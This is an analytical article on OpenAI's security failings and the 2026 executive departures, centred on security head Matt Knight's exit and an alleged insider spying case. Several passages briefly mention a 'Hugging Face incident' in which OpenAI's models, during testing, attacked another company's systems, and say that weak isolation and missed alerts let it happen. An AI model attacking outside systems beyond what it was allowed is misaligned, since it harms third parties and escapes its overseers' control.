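On 13 October the US Justice Department announced the arrest of Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi national who worked as an engineer at OpenAI. Prosecutors accused him of installing an audio recorder, hidden in toilet paper, in an executive conference room in San Francisco. AsiaOne ran Reuters' report with a surveillance video still of a man identified as Alfozan looking behind a television where the device had been. His lawyers did not respond to Reuters' request for comment. 凤凰网 reported in November that he had pleaded not guilty.

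According to a court filing, Alfozan also used an employee AI tool to find internal documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and to learn which OpenAI officials were most likely to meet Saudi ministers. Reuters reported that a Saudi royal in regular contact with him had tried to recruit him for a new AI company in Saudi Arabia.

If the accusations are true, this was the kind of insider threat that OpenAI's stricter vetting in 2025 was supposed to prevent. The alleged searches are as notable as the recorder. A tool that searches all of a company's documents helps honest staff, but it also lets a dishonest employee find documents without knowing where to look. The tool should show employees only what their jobs require, which is difficult if the company hasn't decided who needs access to what.

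OpenAI found the recorder, and its spokesperson Elana Widmann said the company's recent actions showed that its security programme was "doing its job". She had a point, because no employer can prevent every attempt by someone it has let into the building. But finding one recorder doesn't show how many other attempts OpenAI missed.

### The older warnings reported by Reuters

Several former employees told Reuters that the device did not surprise them. Reuters reported on 3 November, citing five people familiar with the matter, that staff had raised security concerns even before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022. The employees took these concerns to top leaders and the board, arguing that controls were so lax that outsiders, including foreign governments, could get sensitive information about OpenAI's technology fairly easily.

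Their main example was the company's code. OpenAI kept most of it in a single repository, and anyone with access could see technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their work. OpenAI also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack. The repository was so large and complicated that a thief might once have struggled to find anything useful in it, but an AI agent can now search it quickly.

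This is the same weakness that the 2023 hack exposed in the staff forum.

The five people also said that OpenAI did not regularly review the security of the internal environments where it tested models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* (2026). This problem was more closely related to the Hugging Face incident. In June 2024, OpenAI had reported in the paper to which Knight contributed that an outside firm had tested its research systems. Both accounts can be true, since one penetration test is not a regular review. It would have been reasonable to expect more frequent checks, since OpenAI was teaching models to hack in these environments.

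OpenAI replied that it kept much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the main repository did not contain model weights. It also said it now reviewed its internal tools regularly. One of the five people agreed that the company had restricted access to sensitive work. These statements are consistent with the claim that access was much wider in earlier years, and the word "now" suggests that the regular reviews are recent.

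Some employees left their meetings thinking that management cared more about keeping up with rivals than about security. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April 2026, made a similar argument about AI companies in general, writing on X that their leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". The trade-off was partly real, because extra controls take up engineers' time and slow research. Reuters also noted that relatively open research helps companies recruit.

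These warnings are the most relevant to Knight, because he was head of security in 2021 and 2022, when staff may have raised some of them. Any from before June 2020 came too early to concern him.

At least some of the meetings probably took place after ChatGPT's launch, because Reuters named Anthropic among the rivals management was trying to keep up with, and Anthropic released its first chatbot in 2023. Knight was still in charge of security then.

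Reuters did not say how many employees gave the warnings, and the five people it cited may not all have done so. It said the warnings went to leaders and the board but did not single out Knight or his department.

### Did the security department fail, or did executives overrule it?

The Reuters and Times reports don't show whether the security team learned of a danger and did nothing, or asked for a fix that executives refused. The team would be at fault in the first case, but the executives would be mostly at fault in the second, so the reports are not clear evidence against whoever ran security.

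OpenAI provided the best evidence of a mistake by security staff. On 27 June its on-call responders looked into the suspicious activity, understood roughly where it came from and advised that the test could continue. No executive is known to have overruled them. Wardle's stalled report is another example of poor work that can't easily be blamed on a release deadline.

The e-mails are evidence that executives rejected a warning because they were in a hurry. But it isn't clear whether the two employees worked in security, or which executives answered them. Stuckey shared many security decisions with Brockman, so he could have been one of the people who refused, or he could have agreed with the employees and lost the argument. The evidence shows at most that executives overruled two employees, which doesn't establish that they overruled the security department.

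There is even less evidence about Knight's years. A head of security would normally be expected to push for narrower access to code and regular reviews of testing environments. Knight may have asked for both and failed to get the money or the engineers, which would fit Aschenbrenner's complaint that managers refused to pay for basic measures. He may also have thought other risks were more urgent, since a small team protecting a fast-growing company has to choose. Unless the e-mails or minutes from those years become public, it would be unjustified to blame him for the lapses or to assume that he fought against them.

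Knight's departure is also a poor explanation for what went wrong in July. The problems Reuters described existed years before he left, and he had handed over responsibility for the company's defences about a year before the attack. His staying could have made a difference only if OpenAI had moved him back to his old job or people had kept asking for his advice.

### The autumn security measures

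In August, Thibault Sottiaux, the product executive who took charge of securing OpenAI's internal systems, reassigned a quarter of the company's "production engineers" to security work, according to one of Reuters' sources. EconoTimes reported OpenAI's statement that 25% of its "product engineers" had taken part in a security sprint, a short, concentrated effort to find and fix weaknesses. These are probably the same people. "Product engineers" fits Sottiaux's usual job better, since they build what customers use, while production engineers keep systems running.

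Either way, this was a serious commitment, because those engineers would otherwise have been working on products OpenAI could sell. It also suggests that the company thought it was far behind. As a product executive, Sottiaux could move engineers whom a CISO would have had to request from another department. The risk is that he also has products to deliver, and would have to choose between them and security when a deadline approached.

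On 2 November OpenAI announced another sprint, in which researchers from Cathedral Systems would work with its teams and models. It gave no starting date and did not promise to publish what the researchers find. Outsiders are useful here because they don't depend on OpenAI's managers for promotion, but they still need the company to give them access.

OpenAI also promised larger bug bounties, the rewards it pays to outsiders who report flaws, Hale (2026) reported the next day in *'Traditional cyber defenses alone are no longer sufficient'*. Rewards for critical findings would rise more than fourfold, but OpenAI did not give the new amounts or say when they would apply. It had already raised its maximum reward from $20,000 to $100,000 in March 2025, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max* (2025).

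A high maximum reward matters little if OpenAI rarely pays it. Hacktron received $6,500 for finding a route into the company's internal messages, and even four times that would have been $26,000, roughly a quarter of the maximum at the time. Larger rewards should also bring in more reports, including poor ones, and Wardle's report had already waited too long, so OpenAI will also need more people to read them.

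## How Knight's exit compares with other departures from OpenAI

Knight's exit looks more like an ordinary executive departure than like the resignations that people have read as warnings. In his farewell note, he thanked his colleagues and mentioned a product launch. About two weeks later, at least four senior people at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, quit within a week. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) called this "loud quitting" and concluded that people responsible for AI safety were leaving over ethical concerns. One of them, the Anthropic researcher Mrinank Sharma, posted a two-page resignation letter with footnotes.

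| Who left, and when | Reason given | Public criticism | Successor | What became of the post or team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miles Brundage, AGI readiness, October 2024 | Limits on publishing, among others | Yes | None for the team | OpenAI disbanded the team and split up its work |
| Hannah Wong, communications, January 2026 | Time with family before the next job | None known | Interim head, with a search planned | Department continued |
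| Matt Knight, security products, January 2026 | Aardvark had launched | None known | CISO already in post; nobody named for products | Aardvark became Codex Security |
| Johannes Heidecke, safety systems, July 2026 | Reports linked it to a reorganisation | None known | Interim head | Safety teams moved under a research executive |
| Brad Lightcap, special projects, August 2026 | To "start something new" | None; he praised OpenAI | Nobody named | He had left his main post in April |

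Brundage gave the clearest warning of the five. He led a team that worked on policies to prepare OpenAI and society for artificial general intelligence (AGI). On leaving, he wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for it, according to Obsolete, a newsletter about AI and politics. Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, wrote that Brundage's exit and another former researcher's copyright allegations raised serious questions about the company's methods and culture. But Brundage's criticism covered the whole industry, and he wrote that OpenAI had offered to support his next work.

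Wong is the closest match to Knight. She joined in 2021, built the communications department and left at the end of January 2026 with public thanks from Altman, as Axios' *OpenAI comms chief Hannah Wong to depart the company* (2025) reported. She became a chief officer in August 2024, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI CCO Hannah Wong to leave the company in January* (2025). Knight became one a month later. No evidence shows that the two exits were connected. Both had spent about five years turning a small lab's function into a large department, which is a natural point to leave.

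Lightcap, like Knight, gave up his main job before he left the company. He was chief operating officer until April 2026, then worked on special projects for four months. Forlini (2026), in *Long-time OpenAI exec Brad Lightcap is leaving the ChatGPT maker*, quoted him as saying he believed in OpenAI "more than ever". Lightcap also said he had created the first version of several teams there, including corporate security. That may partly explain who looked after security before Knight arrived in 2020.

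Forlini named money as a possible motive, which farewell notes rarely mention. OpenAI had recently let employees sell shares, and two former employees said many people had made around $10 million. Knight joined early enough that he may have held valuable shares too, but his finances aren't public.

Heidecke's exit is harder to classify. Wired reported it on 10 July, and Jackson Chen's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (2026) summarised the report the next day. That was also the day OpenAI's models first got into Hugging Face's systems. The attack therefore can't have caused his departure, though an internal team had noticed models misbehaving in May. He isn't known to have criticised OpenAI, and people read his exit as a warning mainly because of what happened to his department. Nothing similar happened to the security department when Knight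 left, since Stuckey was already running it.

Knight is not known to have complained publicly in the months since his note, but silence is only weak evidence that someone left happily. Aschenbrenner had to give up shares to keep his freedom to speak, and others who left may have chosen to keep their shares. Some people also take time to explain why they left.

### Security and safety are different jobs

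Security protects the company and its models from attack, such as a spy copying a model's weights. Safety is about preventing harm done by the models, such as a chatbot teaching a user how to make a poison, which can happen without a security breach.

Knight worked on security. Heidecke's department trained models to behave well and tested them for dangerous abilities, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. A CISO would not normally run either kind of work, so outsiders could learn little from Knight's departure about how carefully OpenAI was testing its models.

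Safety and security overlap. In the Hugging Face incident, the models' decision to attack another company was a safety problem, while the weak isolation and missed alerts were security problems. OpenAI also put both under one board committee, which is the best argument for counting Knight among the safety departures. In April 2025, Obsolete wrote that of the staff originally on the committee, only Knight and Pachocki still had the same or similar jobs. By that count, Knight's exit left at most one. But he had lost his committee seat in September 2024, so his exit did not change who oversaw safety.

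### What David Robinson's job was

News coverage of another resignation shows how easily readers can confuse the two fields. David Robinson left OpenAI around the end of September 2026 and explained why in an Atlantic essay on 3 October. Sputnik's *OpenAI Safety Head David Robinson Resigns* (2026) overstated his title in the headline but described him in the article as head of the safety systems transparency team. LADbible's *OpenAI safety expert quits* (2026) called him "safety systems lead", which was roughly Heidecke's old job.

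The narrower title is almost certainly right. The Russian newspaper Vedomosti also gave it, citing Business Insider, which got it from an OpenAI representative. OpenAI had also called Saachi Jain its head of safety in August. According to the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, Robinson worked on a team called Trustworthy AI, within the safety systems department. His group wrote system cards, which are documents dozens of pages long that OpenAI publishes with important new models. They cover how OpenAI trained a model, which dangerous abilities it found and what risks remain after its safeguards.

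Some headlines placed him in a different field. The Ukrainian site InternetUA called him an employee of OpenAI's *sluzhba bezpeky*, or "security service", which would have put him in Stuckey's department. Ukrainian, Russian and Chinese commonly use one word for both safety and security, so a translator has to work out which one a job involves. Vedomosti's headline, about the head of OpenAI's *bezopasnost*, could mean either. Even Sputnik's English article was tagged "security". Someone who saw only the headlines could have concluded that OpenAI had lost two security chiefs in a year.

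Robinson's criticism carries nearly as much weight despite his smaller job. He had overseen the safety reports for 12 launches of advanced models and helped draft OpenAI's framework for severe risks, according to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). He objected to OpenAI's habit of releasing a system and strengthening its safeguards when problems appear. He argued that this method guarantees occasional failures, which get bigger as the models become more capable. He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants, with enough layers of backup that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster.

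Trial and error is a good way to improve a product when errors do little harm, and real users find problems that testers miss. Robinson's argument is strongest for failures that a company can't undo. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary. It also said it was tightening security in its research and testing systems (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). Tighter security was a reasonable response after Hugging Face, but it didn't directly address Robinson's complaint about safety.

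Robinson gave a criticism as his reason for leaving, and OpenAI had not named a successor when the news broke. On these points his departure resembled Brundage's and differed from Knight's.

### Two readings of the 2026 departures

By 21 August, Business Insider had counted 13 senior departures from OpenAI that year. TechRadar's *OpenAI data center chief leaves the company as exec exodus continues* counted Chris Malone, the head of data centres, as the fourteenth. It noted that he was among the least senior people on the list, and such totals depend heavily on who counts as senior.

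Critics think safety is losing influence at OpenAI. Heidecke, Sandhini Agarwal, Joshua Achiam and Chloé Bakalar, who had each led work on safety, ethics or the company's mission, left in July and August. OpenAI had also dissolved three teams responsible for long-term risks: superalignment in May 2024, Brundage's team that October and Mission Alignment in February 2026. Jan Leike, who had co-led superalignment, wrote when he left that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

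After Heidecke's exit, safety teams reported to Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety. OpenAI's chief research officer told staff that this would give safety an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models and launches. Critics replied that a safety team inside research has less independence and would find it harder to block a launch. Both effects are plausible, because an early objection is easier to act on, but the person who hears it may also be responsible for finishing the model.

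The Financial Times then reported that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) reports the company's statement that its leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. The dispute is partly about wording, since both sides described separate leaders for separate risks. Splitting the work puts it closer to the engineers, and warnings sent to a central team can go unread. But splitting the work also makes it harder to notice that two small problems are related, which is roughly what went wrong before the Hugging Face attack.

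Greg Brockman told CNBC in August that OpenAI's executive turnover was not unusual. He said the company was so much in the spotlight that "every departure gets scrutinized in a way that it doesn't otherwise". He added, "I'm a constant, Sam is a constant", as quoted in The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills*.

Brockman was right about the scrutiny, since few companies make international news when they lose a head of data centres. That explains why the public hears about the departures, but to show that their number is normal, he would have needed figures from similar companies. He also had an interest in sounding calm, because OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public and he had taken over the duties of Fidji Simo, one of the executives who had left. Some investors were worried, according to TechCentral.ie's *Departure of OpenAI top executives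 causes unrest among investors ahead of IPO* (2026).

Sources who spoke to Axios for *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) defended the exits more bluntly, and one described them as a long-overdue clearing-out of underperforming leaders. This may explain some of the changes in sales, but it doesn't fit well with Simo, who left because of illness, or with Lightcap, whose announcement contained no hint of poor performance.

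People also left sales, products and data centres, so the departures alone don't show that OpenAI was pushing safety aside. The repeated reorganisations are better evidence for that criticism. But OpenAI slowed one model in August and cancelled another's release in September over safety concerns, so somebody there could still stop a launch.

Knight's exit doesn't fit either reading well. He left months before the summer wave, and OpenAI didn't close the security department or move it under another executive at the time. Security later went through something similar to safety's reorganisation when Sottiaux, a product executive, took charge of the effort to secure internal systems, but this was a response to the summer's problems rather than to a vacancy Knight had left.

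### How long CISOs usually stay

Knight spent five years and seven months at OpenAI and led its security for about four and a half of them, but he probably held the CISO title for less than a year. Whether his tenure was long or short for a CISO depends on which of these periods is counted.

Published averages for CISO tenure also vary. Korn Ferry, a recruitment firm, cites unnamed studies that put the average at 18 to 26 months. EMA, an IT research firm, mentions an "oft-cited" figure of 32 months. The research firm Forrester found an average of four years among CISOs at Fortune 500 companies. It found a similar figure in Europe, and its paper *European Organizations Struggle To Attain Diversity In Their CISO Leadership Roles* dismissed the popular two-year average as a myth.

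Forrester's figure is the most useful because it comes from the firm's own research on identifiable companies. EMA's data cast doubt on the shortest estimates, since only 22.1% of CISOs had been in the job for under two years. That share would probably be much larger if CISOs lasted about two years on average.

*2026 Report Finds Executive-Level CISO Titles More Prevalent than Ever* (Hildreth, 2026) gives a still higher average tenure of nine years, based on a survey of 662 CISOs by the research firm IANS and the recruiter Artico Search. But most of them had been CISO at several organisations, so this is apparently the length of a career rather than of one job.

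Knight led security at OpenAI for slightly longer than Forrester's four-year average. The comparison is rough because most Fortune 500 companies are older and more settled than OpenAI, and Knight started when there was hardly a department to run. His short time with the title itself reflects when OpenAI gave out titles more than how long he stayed.

His next step, an executive role in security products, was also common. Nearly seven in ten CISOs in the IANS survey were open to changing jobs within a year, some of them to a related executive role. Knight stayed a long time by OpenAI's standards. He left after five and a half years, while Robinson described himself as one of the company's longest-serving employees after three and a half.
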